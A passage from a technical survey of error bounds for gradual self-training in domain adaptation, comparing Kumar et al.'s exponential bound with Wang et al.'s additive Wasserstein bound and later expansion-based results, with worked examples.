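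Each round therefore adds at most alpha_0, which gives the result. The second step fails under drift. In the doubling example, h(x) = x has a U of 0.0002 on the source domain, 0.005 on domain 1 and 0.16 on domain 11, because larger and larger batches stop just short of the boundary.

In Example A.8 of Kumar and colleagues, one round of self-training nearly doubles the loss without any distribution shift. Suppose half of all examples are negatives at −10, positives at 0 make up 1%, positives at 1 make up 0.9%, and the remaining positives are at 10. The starting classifier, h_0(x) = x − 0.001, gets only the points at 0 wrong, so its error is 1%. Those points lie so close to the boundary that its loss on its own pseudo-labels is also almost 1%. The classifier h(x) = x − 2 fits the wrong pseudo-labels at 0 perfectly but misclassifies the points at 1, so its loss on the pseudo-labels is 0.9%.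 Training therefore selects it, or another classifier that makes the same predictions, and the true error rises from 1% to 1.9%.

A second round changes nothing here. After one doubling, no example has a score between −1 and 1, so U is zero and the loss can't rise again.

### Spherical classes: error that does not accumulate

Requiring every domain to be identical is a strong restriction. In Section 4 of their paper, Kumar and colleagues let the data drift but restrict its shape. Each class is a spherical Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. In domain t, the positive class is centred at μ_t and the negative class at −μ_t, both with spread σ_t. A classifier is a vector w of length at most 1, and its prediction for x is the sign of w·x. The best direction is towards the positive centre, w*_t = μ_t/‖μ_t‖.

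Theorem 4.1 has four conditions:

- The centre moves by at most B/4 at each step, for some B > 0.
- The centre is always at least B from the origin.
- The starting classifier is within 1/4 of the best direction for the source. For a vector of length 1, this is an angle of about 14 degrees.
- The unlabelled data are unlimited.

The final classifier is then exactly the best one for the target, however long the chain. The second condition keeps the classes from swapping places in a single step, but they may swap over many steps. If the centre moves around a circle of radius B in steps of length B/4, it turns by about 14 degrees each time. After 13 steps the positives are roughly where the negatives began, and the classifier has tracked them throughout.

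The best classifier still makes mistakes, because the two clouds overlap. If the centres are 2σ from the origin, it gets 2.3% of the examples wrong in each domain. The bound from Theorem 3.2 would multiply this error at later steps, but the actual error stays at 2.3%.

#### The proof

The update in this theorem minimizes an unlabelled loss like the U above. It may use the ramp, hinge or logistic loss, evaluated at the size of the score, |w·x|. The new classifier is the vector with the lowest U among those of length at most 1 that lie within 1/2 of the old classifier. The restriction to nearby vectors is necessary because w and −w have the same U, so a search over all vectors could return a classifier with every prediction reversed.

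First, the new optimum must be close enough to the old classifier for self-training to reach it. When a centre at least B from the origin moves by at most B/4, its direction changes by at most 1/4. The old classifier was within 1/4 of the old optimum, so it is within 1/2 of the new one.

It remains to show that no other vector in the search region has a U as low as that of the optimum, w*. Lengthening a vector makes every score larger in size and lowers U, so only vectors of length 1 need checking. We can compare any other such vector w with w* by reflecting space across the plane midway between them. The reflection swaps the two vectors, so the score of w at any point equals the score of w* at the mirror image. Within each pair of mirror-image points, w* therefore has the larger score at one and w has the larger score at the other, by the same amount. The point where w* has the larger score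 is always the more likely of the two, because the clouds are centred along the direction of w*, so summing over all pairs gives w* a strictly lower U.

Each update therefore lands exactly on the new optimum and removes any error in the old classifier's direction. In the recursion e_(t+1) ≤ a·e_t + b, where e_t is the distance from the best direction, both a and b are zero as long as e_t is at most 1/4. This result depends mainly on the spherical shape, which guarantees that the densest regions lie on the side of the true optimum. The doubling example breaks this guarantee by placing small, isolated clusters near the boundary.

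#### The gap in the theorem

Theorem 4.1 applies to the vector that minimizes U within the search region, but Kumar and colleagues state that they do not show that self-training reaches this vector. Earlier work had shown only that a round of self-training does not increase U. Self-training could stop improving before it reaches the minimizer, or need many rounds in each domain, so the theorem describes an idealized version of the algorithm.

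Two later results narrow the gap for a single target domain. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) study a classifier that has learned to rely on a misleading feature, such as the colour of a digit, which correlates with the label in the source but not in the target. They analyse a version of self-training that assigns new pseudo-labels after every small training step, and prove that this is equivalent to descending directly on U. When the useful feature is a mixture of two Gaussians and the starting classifier is accurate enough, the procedure converges to the best classifier. On the order of 1/ε⁴ unlabelled examples are enough to reach a precision of ε.

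The need for a sufficiently accurate starting model also showed up in the 2020 experiments. When colour matched the digit in 95% of the source images, self-training raised accuracy on the target from 82% to 91%. When colour matched in 97%, the starting accuracy was only 72%, and self-training lowered it to 67%.

*Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (2021) covers a broader family of rotationally symmetric classes. If the first pseudo-labels have an error below a fixed constant, repeated self-training comes within ε of the lowest possible error. The number of unlabelled examples it needs grows roughly as d/ε², where d is the number of input dimensions. The data do not drift in this result, but it suggests how self-training could avoid accumulating error across a drifting chain, by running enough rounds in each domain to bring the error back down before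 the next shift pushes it above the constant.

Kumar and colleagues also ran ordinary gradual self-training on non-spherical Gaussian data in 100 dimensions, with only 500 unlabelled examples in each of ten intermediate domains. Accuracy on the target was 98.8%, compared with 47.7% for the unadapted classifier. This supports the theorem less than it appears to, because the class centres were typically at least 10 apart and the spread in any direction was at most about 0.3. The classes hardly overlapped, so success would also follow from a simple margin argument.

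### More assumptions or another algorithm

Kumar and colleagues conclude from the doubling example that a bound with less than exponential growth needs either further assumptions about the data or a different algorithm. They believe a different algorithm is unlikely to work, but they offer no proof. The example covers only gradual self-training, and an algorithm biased towards boundaries in wide empty gaps would have solved it from the start. Such a bias would fail in other cases, though, because some mistakes cannot be detected from unlabelled data.

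The Gaussian theorem takes the first route, but it requires an assumption that few real data sets satisfy. Wang and colleagues prove an additive bound for the same algorithm, under assumptions they describe as *more* general than those of 2020. Their bound is hard to reconcile with an example where the error doubles every two steps. The explanation is in which quantities the bound adds up.

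## The 2022 bound: error that adds up with the total shift

In the doubling example, the error grows exponentially with the number of steps but only linearly with the distance the data travel. A batch that crosses the boundary moves by almost 2, so each extra percentage point of error requires 1% of all examples to move that far. The error doubles every two steps because the batches double in size, and the average distance travelled doubles with them. An additive bound based on distance instead of steps, such as the one Wang and colleagues published in 2022, is therefore consistent with this example.

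They wanted to resolve the conflict between the 2020 bound and the experiments in which more intermediate domains helped. They asked how the number of domains affects the error on the target, whether there is a best number, and where the intermediate domains should lie. In the longer journal version of the work, by He and colleagues, each additional step adds error because it trains on pseudo-labels, but it also brings n more examples, for a total of about nT. They argue that the 2020 bound misses this trade-off.

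### The assumptions of 2020 and 2022

| | 2020 bound | 2022 bound |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Ramp loss | Any K-Lipschitz loss |
| Classifiers | R-Lipschitz | R-Lipschitz |
| Measure of shift | W-infinity within each class | W-p for any p ≥ 1, on inputs and labels together |
| Largest step | Less than 1/R | No limit |
| Best classifier in each domain | Loss of at most alpha* | No condition |
| Class proportions | Fixed | Free to change |
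| Inputs | No fixed limit on their length | Length at most 1 |
| Complexity of the class | At most B/√n | At most B/√n |
| Pseudo-labels | Hard | The classifier's own output |

W-p generalizes the average distance W-1. It is the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distance moved, under the transport plan that makes this value smallest. Larger values of p give more weight to long moves, and W-infinity is the limit as p goes to infinity.

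A K-Lipschitz loss changes by at most K for each unit of change in the score or the label. The ramp loss still qualifies with K = 1, because reversing a label from −1 to 1 changes the label by 2 and the loss by at most 1. The hinge loss qualifies only if the scores are bounded. At a score of 9, reversing the label raises the hinge loss from 0 to 10, so K must be at least 5. Limiting the length of the inputs helps bound the scores, because an R-Lipschitz classifier's scores can vary by at most 2R over a ball of radius 1.

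The theorem applies only to Lipschitz losses, and classification error is not one because it jumps between 0 and 1 when a score changes sign. The theorem therefore bounds the error rate only if the loss it uses is never below the error, as with the ramp loss.

The 2020 proof needs a margin because it counts wrong pseudo-labels, and a hard label flips when an example crosses the boundary. The 2022 proof bounds the average loss instead. When both the loss and the classifier are Lipschitz, with constants K and R, moving an example by a distance d changes its loss by at most K·R·d, wherever the example starts. The proof therefore needs neither a margin nor a cap on the size of each shift.

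Dropping the condition on class proportions helps little when those proportions change a lot. The 2022 distance treats an example and its label as a single point (x, y), so changing the label counts as a move of length 2. In the earlier case, negatives go from 2% of a domain to half of it, and the classifier gets every negative wrong. At least 48% of the examples must change label, so W-1 is at least 0.96. The theorem now covers this shift, but the distance is so large that the bound is vacuous.

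### Lemma 1: how much a shift can change the loss

Lemma 1 concerns a single classifier h that nobody retrains. Let P be the old domain, Q the new one, and L_P(h) and L_Q(h) the average loss of h on each. Then

|L_P(h) − L_Q(h)| ≤ K·√(R² + 1)·W_p(P, Q).

The proof compares the two domains one pair of examples at a time.

1. Take any coupling of P and Q, which is a transport plan that pairs each old example (x, y) with a new one (x′, y′). The old examples in these pairs have distribution P and the new ones have distribution Q. The difference between the two average losses is therefore the average, over all pairs, of the difference in loss within a pair.
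2. Within a pair, change the score first and the label second. Because the loss is K-Lipschitz in both, it changes by at most K·|h(x) − h(x′)| + K·|y − y′|.
3. The classifier is R-Lipschitz, so this is at most K·(R·‖x − x′‖ + |y − y′|).
4. Write a for the distance between the inputs and b for the distance between the labels. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives R·a + b ≤ √(R² + 1)·√(a² + b²), and √(a² + b²) is the straight-line distance between the points (x, y) and (x′, y′).
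5. The loss difference is now at most K·√(R² + 1) times the average distance between paired points. This holds for every coupling, so it holds for the one with the smallest average, which is W-1. Since W-1 is never larger than W-p, the lemma follows for every p.

Wang and colleagues measure the distance between two points as a + b. With this distance, the larger of R and 1 could replace √(R² + 1), so their constant is slightly loose. If no label changes along the plan, b is always 0 and the constant falls to K·R.

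The last step shows that being able to choose p adds little. The bound is tightest for p = 1, and it holds for any other p only because the distance is then at least as large as for p = 1. The lemma improves on the 2020 theory by using an average, which a few outliers barely affect. If K = R = 1 and one example in a hundred moves by a distance of 1, the 2020 theorem does not apply, but by Lemma 1 the loss changes by at most 0.014.

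### Proposition 1: one step of self-training

Lemma 1 covers the old classifier on the new domain. Proposition 1 adds the retraining. Let h be the old classifier, and let h′ be the one trained on h's pseudo-labels for n examples from Q. Then, with probability at least 1 − delta,

|L_Q(h′) − L_P(h)| ≤ O( W_p(P, Q) + (K·B + √log(1/delta))/√n ).

The O(…) notation omits constant factors. The omitted factor is K·√(R² + 1), from Lemma 1, for the shift term and a plain number for the sampling term.

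The proof first applies Lemma 1 to move h from P to Q, which gives the shift term. It then shows that h′ does about as well on Q as h. This step assumes that h′ reproduces every pseudo-label in the sample, so the two classifiers have the same loss on the sample. The additive form of the bound depends on this assumption. The standard result on sampling error, which the 2020 proof also uses, limits the gap between each classifier's loss on the sample and its loss on Q. These two gaps make up the sampling term.

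In the 2022 bound, the growth factor a in the recursion e_(t+1) ≤ a·e_t + b is 1. The factor of 2 in the 2020 bound allows for new mistakes on top of those copied from the pseudo-labels. A classifier that reproduces every pseudo-label in the sample makes no new mistakes on that sample, so the old mistakes count only once.

The inequality limits improvement as well as harm. If it holds, one step of self-training can lower the loss by no more than the shift and the sampling error combined.

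### Adding up the steps

Let L_t be the loss of h_t on domain t and Δ_t the distance between domains t − 1 and t. Applying Proposition 1 to each step gives

L_1 ≤ L_0 + K·√(R² + 1)·Δ_1 + v,

L_2 ≤ L_1 + K·√(R² + 1)·Δ_2 + v,

and so on, where v is the sampling term for one step. Substituting each line into the next leaves a plain sum:

L_T ≤ L_0 + K·√(R² + 1)·(Δ_1 + … + Δ_T) + T·v.

The distances add up to TΔ, the path length, so Wang and colleagues write the result as

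L_T ≤ L_0 + O( TΔ + T·(K·B + √log(1/delta))/√n ).

(As in the 2020 bound, log(1/delta) should become log(T/delta) to cover all T steps together.)

For example, let K = R = 1, with a starting loss of 0.01, a path length of 0.1 and unlimited data. The bound is 0.01 + √2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.15. It is the same whether the chain covers the path in one step or in a thousand, because each step adds to the bound only in proportion to the distance it covers.

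Suppose that every example on this path moves the same distance at each step and that alpha* is 0. The 2020 bound is then 2.2% for one step, 8.9% for three, 17.7% for four, and more than 100% for seven. The additive bound is weaker than the 2020 bound for up to three steps and stronger from the fourth step on.

The result depends heavily on R. When inputs have length at most 1, a classifier with R = 1 can give every example a score margin of 1 only if all the positives are at one end of the unit ball and all the negatives are at the other. Classes 0.2 apart require R to be at least 10, and with R = 10 the same path of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.01 + 10.05 × 0.1, which is just over 100%. So the additive bound becomes vacuous once the examples have moved by about 1/R on average over the whole chain, whereas in the 2020 theory 1/R limits only each separate step.

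With finite data, the number of steps matters again. If v has the same constants as the sampling error in the 2020 theorem, 10,000 examples per domain add about 7.5 percentage points to the bound per step on a chain of ten steps, or 75 in all. To keep the total constant, n must grow with the square of T. This growth is fast, but much slower than in the 2020 bound, where each extra step multiplies the required n by at least 4.

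### Treating each example as a round

The telescoped bound still does not explain the experiments that prompted the work. For a fixed path length, the shift term stays the same as T grows and the sampling term rises, so adding domains never lowers the bound. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and use online learning to seek a more optimistic bound.

Online learning studies a learner that receives data in rounds and updates itself after each one. Wang and colleagues start from a result by Kuznetsov and Mohri on forecasting time series whose distribution drifts. It bounds the loss in the latest round by four quantities:

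- a weighted average of the losses over all rounds,
- the discrepancy, which measures how much the latest round can differ from that average,
- the complexity of the class of classifiers,
- a term for chance variation, which shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

If each domain is one round, a chain with ten steps has only eleven rounds. The chance term is then about 1/√11, or 0.3, no matter how many examples each domain supplies. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues treat each example as a round. They picture the learner storing incoming examples in a buffer of size n, then retraining and emptying the buffer each time it fills. The algorithm is unchanged, but the chain now has n(T + 1) rounds. With 10,000 examples per domain, the chance term drops from 0.3 to 0.003.

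The discrepancy does not grow under this change, because examples from the same domain have the same distribution. For a chain that ends in domain T, with weights q_0 to q_T that add up to 1, it is

disc(q) = the largest value, over all allowed h, of [ loss of h on domain T − Σ q_t × (loss of h on domain t) ].

Lemma 1 bounds this discrepancy. If the steps are equal, domain t is at most (T − t)·Δ from the target, so any classifier's loss differs between the two by at most K·√(R² + 1)·(T − t)·Δ. With equal weights, the average distance to the target is half the path length, and the discrepancy is at most K·√(R² + 1)·TΔ/2, or about 0.07 in the example above. If most of the shift comes in the last step, the average distance is closer to the full path length, but it is still of order TΔ.

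Wang and colleagues also state that equal weights minimize this upper bound. That is a mistake, since putting all the weight on the target reduces the discrepancy to zero. Equal weights do minimize the chance term, which would rise from 1/√(n(T + 1)) to 1/√n if only the target's examples counted.

The complexity measure is a sequential version of Rademacher complexity, in which each example may depend on the random signs drawn so far. The examples sit at the nodes of a binary tree, and each random sign decides which branch to take next. For linear classifiers, this complexity after N rounds is at most R/√N. For neural networks with J layers, it is of order R·√((log N)^(3(J−1))/N).

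### The full theorem

Theorem 1 combines these pieces. In its general form, the loss on the target is at most

Σ q_t·L_t + disc(q) + ‖q‖·(1 + O(√log(1/delta))) + O(√log T × the sequential complexity),

where ‖q‖ is the length of the vector of weights on the individual examples. For neural networks with J layers, Wang and colleagues reduce this to L_0 + O(…), with the terms in the table inside the brackets.

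| Term | Where it comes from | In the telescoped bound? |
|---|---|---|
| TΔ | Path length | Yes |
| T/√n | Retraining on n examples at each step | Yes |
| T·√(log(1/delta)/n) | Confidence in each retraining | Yes |
| 1/√(nT) | Chance variation over all rounds | No |
| √((log nT)^(3J−2)/(nT)) | Sequential complexity | No |
| √(log(1/delta)/(nT)) | Confidence over all rounds | No |

In the theorem and its proof, the starting loss is outside the brackets, so no hidden constant multiplies it. The abstract in the conference proceedings puts it inside, which would allow a growth factor above 1.

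The online step adds the last three terms and does not tighten the bound. The theorem averages the losses L_t of successive classifiers on their own domains, but the proof averages the losses of the final classifier h_T over all the domains. That average includes the loss of h_T on the target, which is what the theorem is meant to bound. The proof bounds this loss with the telescoped bound, and the steps after that can only make the result larger. In the worked example, with the constants written out and unlimited data, the proof gives about 0.29, while the telescoped bound gives 0.15.

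Averaging the losses L_t, as the theorem is worded, would not help much either. The telescoped bound on L_t includes the shift up to domain t, which on average is half the total shift. The discrepancy adds the other half, so the total shift term does not change.

The three added terms are unnecessary even within this argument. By the definition of the discrepancy, the target loss of h_T is at most its average loss over the domains plus the discrepancy. The extra terms would be necessary if the proof measured the average loss on a sample, which might be unrepresentative, but the proof uses the true average throughout.

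In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct label after each round, so it can measure its past losses, and a low average loss is evidence about the next round. Gradual self-training has no true labels after the source domain. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues describe the reduction as treating the pseudo-labels as ground truth. The true losses on the later domains remain unknown, so the proof must rely on the telescoped bound to limit them.

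The complexity term is also very large for real networks. For three layers, its numerator is (log nT)^7. If the hidden constant is 1, the term is about 16 with 10,000 examples in each of ten domains, and it stays above 1 until the chain has roughly two billion examples in total.

The added terms shrink as T grows, and Wang and colleagues use them to derive a best number of steps. But the minimum of their simplified bound lies below one step for every n, so following the formula in effect means taking the fewest steps that the permitted average step length allows.

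### What the journal version changes

The extended version by He and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2024, keeps the assumptions, the theorem and the proofs, including the claim about equal weights. It adds material on what to do when few or no intermediate domains are available.

The paper's Proposition 2 states that the path length is at least the distance from source to target, with equality when the domains lie in order along the shortest path between them. This follows from applying the triangle inequality T times. The result suggests generating artificial domains along that path, called a Wasserstein geodesic.

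The distances in the bound include labels, but the later domains are unlabeled. For this part of the work, He and colleagues therefore assume that there is a feature space in which the relation between features and labels is the same in every domain (covariate shift). They state that the distance between two domains, labels included, then reduces to the distance between their features.

A path can be short in feature space and still be long in the sense of Theorem 1, even if the labeling rule never changes. Suppose the label is always the sign of a single feature, and all examples are at −0.05 in one domain and at 0.05 in the next. The features move by only 0.1, but every label changes from −1 to 1, so the full distance is more than 2.

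Their algorithm, called GOAT, generates the missing domains in three stages:

1. An encoder, made from the early layers of the network, turns the images of two neighbouring domains into features.
2. Optimal transport pairs the features of one domain with those of the other so that the total cost of the moves is as small as possible.
3. Each generated domain consists of points a fixed fraction of the way along the straight lines between paired features. Gradual self-training then runs through these domains in order.

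If the encoder is also Lipschitz, the combined network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the two constants, so the bound keeps its form.

In tests with two real intermediate domains, adding generated ones raised accuracy from 61.6% to 70.3% on digits rotated by up to 45 degrees, and from 77.0% to 79.9% on the yearbook portraits. These gains are for the number of generated domains that worked best among those He and colleagues tried.

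The results on rotated digits without real intermediate domains give less support for using path length as a guide. Self-training directly on the target reached 50.3% accuracy, and adding four generated domains lowered this to 47.5%. Using four real intermediate domains instead, with digits at evenly spaced angles, raised it to 75.5%. The generated domains were built to lie on the shortest path in feature space, so by the theory they should have done at least as well as the real ones. He et al. suggest that straight lines may follow a rotation poorly. The transport plan also pairs images without knowing their labels, so some of its lines may connect images of different digits.

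## What the additive bound does and does not show

The 2022 bound is additive because its proof assumes that each new classifier reproduces every pseudo-label it trains on. Whether this assumption holds depends on the kind of pseudo-label. When it does hold, self-training has little room to improve the classifier.

### The step that makes the bound additive

The proof of Proposition 1 compares the old classifier h with the new one, h′, on n examples from the new domain Q. Wang and colleagues measure both losses against the true labels, which a proof can use even though the learner never sees them. They then set the two losses equal, reasoning that h′(x) = h(x) for every sampled x. The journal version by He and colleagues keeps this step unchanged, and the rest of the proof is standard.

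The matching step is correct for soft pseudo-labels and a loss that is zero only when the score equals the label, such as the absolute difference. The old classifier h has zero loss on its own scores, so the minimum training loss is zero. Any classifier that reaches this minimum must match h on all n examples.

For linear classifiers, this usually means that training changes nothing. A linear classifier on d input features has d weights and an offset, so its scores on d + 1 points determine it everywhere, unless those points all lie on one hyperplane. Once the sample contains enough points, h′ is identical to h. The same happens at each later step, so the chain ends with the source classifier. The proof is sound in this case, but gradual self-training does no adaptation.

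With smaller samples or more flexible classifiers, two classifiers can agree on the sampled points and differ elsewhere. In the two-point example from the background section, h_0(x) = x_2 gives the points of domain 1 scores of 1/3 and −1/3. The classifier 0.3x_1 + 0.1x_2 gives them the same scores and also classifies both points of domain 2 correctly. Training that favors short weight vectors would return this classifier and avoid the failure. But h_0 fits just as well, and the proposition has to hold for whichever one training returns.

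Real training with soft labels does change classifiers, because it rarely fits the labels exactly. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments with regularized models, soft labels gave an accuracy of 44.1% on rotated digits and 80.1% on the yearbook portraits, while hard labels gave 83.8% and 82.6%. Even the soft-label results were slightly better than those of the unadapted classifier. *Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* finds that soft labels can improve a linear classifier through small updates over many rounds. This improvement depends on a small regularization penalty, which keeps training from matching the old scores exactly.

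### Why hard labels break it

Hard labelling invalidates the matching step, although Wang and colleagues regard it as a small change to the loss. If h gives an example a score of 0.2, the example's hard pseudo-label is 1, and the ramp loss of h on that label is 0.8. Training can now lower the loss by finding a classifier with larger scores, and it will reverse some of the old predictions if that reduces the total.

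In Kumar and colleagues' example without shift, one round of self-training raises the loss from 1% to 1.9%. With unlimited data and identical domains, both terms in Proposition 1 are zero, so the loss should not change. The example's inputs go up to 10, while the 2022 assumptions limit them to 1, but dividing every input by 10 and multiplying R by 10 leaves the scores unchanged. The proposition and the theorem built on it are therefore false for hard labels with the ramp loss.

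Later work often uses this combination. In *Adversarial Self-Training Improves Robustness and Generalization for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Shi and Liu define gradual self-training with hard labels and a multiclass ramp loss. They compare ordinary training with adversarial training, which perturbs each input slightly to make it harder to classify. When some of the pseudo-labels were wrong, adversarial training usually produced the more accurate classifier, even on unperturbed inputs. If both methods only reproduced the pseudo-labels, they would make the same mistakes on the training sample.

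### A version that holds for hard labels

A weaker additive bound survives. Let q be the share of wrong pseudo-labels and g the ramp loss that h′ still has on its pseudo-labels after training. As in the 2020 proof, going back to the true labels adds at most q, so with unlimited data

L_Q(h′) ≤ q + g.

The 2020 proof bounds g only by alpha* + q, so q enters the bound twice, whereas it enters only once if g is zero. The error q of h on Q is at most the loss of h on Q, which Lemma 1 bounds by the old loss plus the shift term. So when g is zero, the upper half of Proposition 1 is correct even for hard labels.

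A network flexible enough to fit any labels would always bring g to zero on its sample, but the sampling error alone would make the bound vacuous. This is because a class that can fit every pattern of labels on n points with a score margin of 1 has a Rademacher complexity of at least 1 on those points.

The argument that Kumar and colleagues use for chains without shift can bound g when g is not zero. We write g_t for the value of g at step t.

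- Training could have kept the old classifier, so g_t is at most that classifier's unlabelled loss U on domain t.
- A shift of average size Δ_t raises U by at most R·Δ_t.
- Before the shift, U was at most g_(t−1), or at most alpha_0 at the start of the chain.

Together these give g_t ≤ alpha_0 + R·(Δ_1 + … + Δ_t). Adding up T equal steps, with Lemma 1 for the shift at each one, gives

L_T ≤ (T + 1)·alpha_0 + (√(R² + 1) + R·(T + 1)/2)·TΔ.

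With no shift, this bound reduces to the linear bound of Kumar and colleagues. If alpha_0 is 1%, R is 1 and ten equal steps cover a path of length 0.01, the bound is about 18%, compared with 2.4% for the published additive bound and more than 1,000% for the 2020 bound. So the bound need not grow exponentially with hard labels when the path is short, although the number of steps now matters even with unlimited data. The term g has the same role as pseudo-label error in some later work, such as *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, which gives each round's pseudo-label error a separate term in its bound.

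### The unadapted classifier has an equal or better bound

Lemma 1 holds for any fixed classifier and any two domains. Applying it to the source classifier h_0, with the source and the target as the two domains, gives

L_T(h_0) ≤ L_0 + K·√(R² + 1)·W_p(source, target).

Since the distance from source to target is at most the path length TΔ, the right-hand side is at most L_0 + K·√(R² + 1)·TΔ, which is the additive bound for gradual self-training with unlimited data. With finite samples, the bound for self-training gains a sampling error at every step, but the bound for h_0 does not, because h_0 is never retrained. The theory therefore guarantees at least as much on every chain for a classifier that ignores the unlabelled data as for one that learns from them.

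In the earlier example with a starting loss of 1% and a path length of 0.1, the bounds for gradual self-training and the unadapted classifier are both about 15% if the path is straight and the data are unlimited. With 10,000 examples in each of ten domains, the bound for gradual self-training rises to about 90%, while the other stays at about 15%.

The difference can be just as large without sampling error if the path is not straight. For example, images from an outdoor camera drift from day to night and back to day. If the last domain is the same as the first, the unadapted classifier has its original loss there, but the additive bound for gradual self-training still includes every shift along the path.

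Self-training may still help, since a classifier's error can be far below its upper bound, but the additive bound is not evidence that it does. This follows directly from the published lemma, although the literature has tended to judge the bound against the 2020 one instead. Wang and colleagues make that comparison, and *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Saberi, Najafi and colleagues, 2024) also presents the additive bound as a significant improvement on the exponential one.

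A better proof from the same assumptions could not fully solve this problem, because those assumptions do not require later domains to have a good classifier. Suppose the positives stay at 1 and the negatives at −1, but the labels of 10% of the examples in each class gradually flip. The path length is 0.2. On the target, h_0(x) = x has a loss of 10%, and no classifier can do better. A bound on the loss that holds for every chain of this length must hold for this one, so it can't be below 10%. The 2020 theory can give a stronger guarantee because it assumes that some classifier has a loss of at most alpha* in every domain.

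### Two chains, two bounds

The two-point example has such a classifier. Both points move by 2/3 at each of two steps, so the path length is 4/3. With K = R = 1, the additive bound is √2 × 4/3 ≈ 1.89, which is vacuous. Since the points move in a straight line, the bound for the unadapted classifier is also 1.89. By contrast, the 2020 theorem guarantees zero loss for gradual self-training with unlimited data, while the unadapted classifier's actual loss is 1.

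The additive bound does not reflect this difference even when it is not vacuous. Suppose that only 10% of the examples in each class make these two moves and the rest stay at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The path is now a tenth as long, and the additive bound is about 19% with or without adaptation. But the unadapted classifier ends with an error of 10%, while gradual self-training ends with none. Retraining on domain 1 prevents this error by restoring the margin. Lemma 1 does not use margins, so a proof that relies on it cannot account for that gain.

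The doubling example has the opposite result. There the classifier stays the same until domain 12, so the matching step holds exactly and Lemma 1 applies directly. When each batch crosses the boundary, the error rises by exactly that batch's share of the examples. With the stops Kumar and colleagues published, each example in the batch moves a total distance of 1.1, and Lemma 1 bounds the rise in loss at √2 × 1.1 ≈ 1.56 times that share. With the repaired stops, the distance is 1.98 and the bound is 2.8 times the share. The table uses the repaired stops and a starting error of 1%.

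| Domain | Longest move in one step | Average distance moved over the last two steps | Actual error | Additive bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.040 | 4.5% | 10.8% |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.079 | 8.5% | 22.0% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.158 | 16.5% | 44.4% |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.317 | 32.5% | 89.2% |

The longest move (W-infinity) stays just below 1/R, so the chain meets the 2020 conditions at every step, but the average move (W-1) doubles every two steps. The additive bound is linear in T only if the average step Δ stays the same as the chain gets longer. In this chain the steps grow exponentially, and the bound grows with them.

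The two theories do not conflict, because the lower bound of Kumar and colleagues concerns the *ratio* of the final loss to the starting loss, which no polynomial in T can bound, while the additive bound concerns the *difference* between them. If the starting error were 0.01% instead of 1%, the error could double more times before reaching 50%, and the ratio would be 5,000 instead of 50. The difference would still be about 50 percentage points, and the path length would still be just under 1.

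Saberi and colleagues also warn that error can escalate exponentially without enough constraints on the distributions. This is compatible with an additive bound too, provided the bound's shift term can grow.

### Path length as a guide

The additive theory is more useful for bounding how much harm a shift can do. Lemma 1 covers any Lipschitz loss, holds even if a few examples move very far, and needs no pseudo-labels or retraining. Wang and colleagues suggest using it in other problems with distribution shift, including group fairness. It can also indicate how long a fixed classifier will remain acceptable. If K = R = 1 and the loss starts at 1%, the loss cannot exceed 5% until the data have moved an average of about 0.028. That distance is hard to measure because it includes changes in labels that nobody has collected.

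Path length has since become a common way to think about these chains. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) describes the shift accumulated along the chain and the way pseudo-label errors propagate as important factors in gradual self-training.

But a short path is not always useful, and the choice of distance matters. For example, gradual self-training did hardly better than direct self-training on the chain that mixed upright and rotated digits. Yet no chain between those two domains can be shorter in W-1, because the chain's twenty equal steps add up to exactly the distance from source to target.

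W-2 squares the distances before averaging, so it gives more weight to long moves. For a single image that jumps from upright to rotated with probability one twentieth at each step, the path length under W-2 is √20 (about 4.5) times the direct distance, so the mixed chain would count as a long detour. The additive bound is tightest with W-1, but W-1 does not distinguish this useless chain from a good one.

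## Bounds from 2021 to 2026 that limit wrong pseudo-labels

The 2020 bound has a growth factor of at least 2, and the additive bound has a growth factor of at least 1, so neither can guarantee that an error shrinks. Later work tries to limit wrong pseudo-labels by making assumptions about the shape of the data, changing the training, or using some true labels. The doubling example is a useful test for each approach.

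### Expansion: correct neighbours outvote mistakes

In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) study a student model trained on pseudo-labels from a teacher model. If a wrongly labelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, and the student must give neighbours the same label, the student can learn the correct label for that example.

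Let B(x) be the set of inputs within a radius r of x or of a slightly altered copy of x. Two examples are neighbours if their sets overlap. Without altered copies, this means they are at most 2r apart. A class expands by a factor c if every sufficiently small group of its examples, together with the group's neighbours in the class, has at least c times the probability of the group alone. The classes must also be well separated, meaning that for at most a share μ of examples x, B(x) contains an input whose true label differs from that of x.

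The student minimizes a weighted sum of its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and its inconsistency, the share of examples whose predicted label changes somewhere in B(x). Suppose the teacher gets less than a third of each class wrong, and groups up to that size expand by a factor c above 3. If e is the teacher's error on the new domain, the student's error e′ satisfies

e′ ≤ 2/(c − 1)·e + 2c/(c − 1)·μ.

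The growth factor 2/(c − 1) is below 1, and at c = 6 it is 0.4. (The theorem also caps c at 1 divided by the largest share of any class that the teacher gets wrong.)

The argument is short for two classes when μ is 0 and the student is perfectly consistent. The true labelling disagrees with the pseudo-labels on a share e of the examples, so suppose the student disagrees with them on at most that share.

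1. Let V be the share of examples that both teacher and student get wrong. With their neighbours, these make up at least c·V, and at least c·V − e of that has correct pseudo-labels.
2. A consistent student gets those neighbours wrong too, so it contradicts at least c·V − e correct pseudo-labels. It also contradicts the e − V wrong ones that it has corrected.
3. The total disagreement is at least (c − 1)·V and at most e, so V is at most e/(c − 1).
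4. The student's new mistakes plus its e − V corrections also come to at most e, so it makes at most V new mistakes. Its total error is at most 2V.

With 5% wrong pseudo-labels and c = 6, the student keeps at most 1% of wrong labels and adds at most 1% of its own.

### Expansion along a chain

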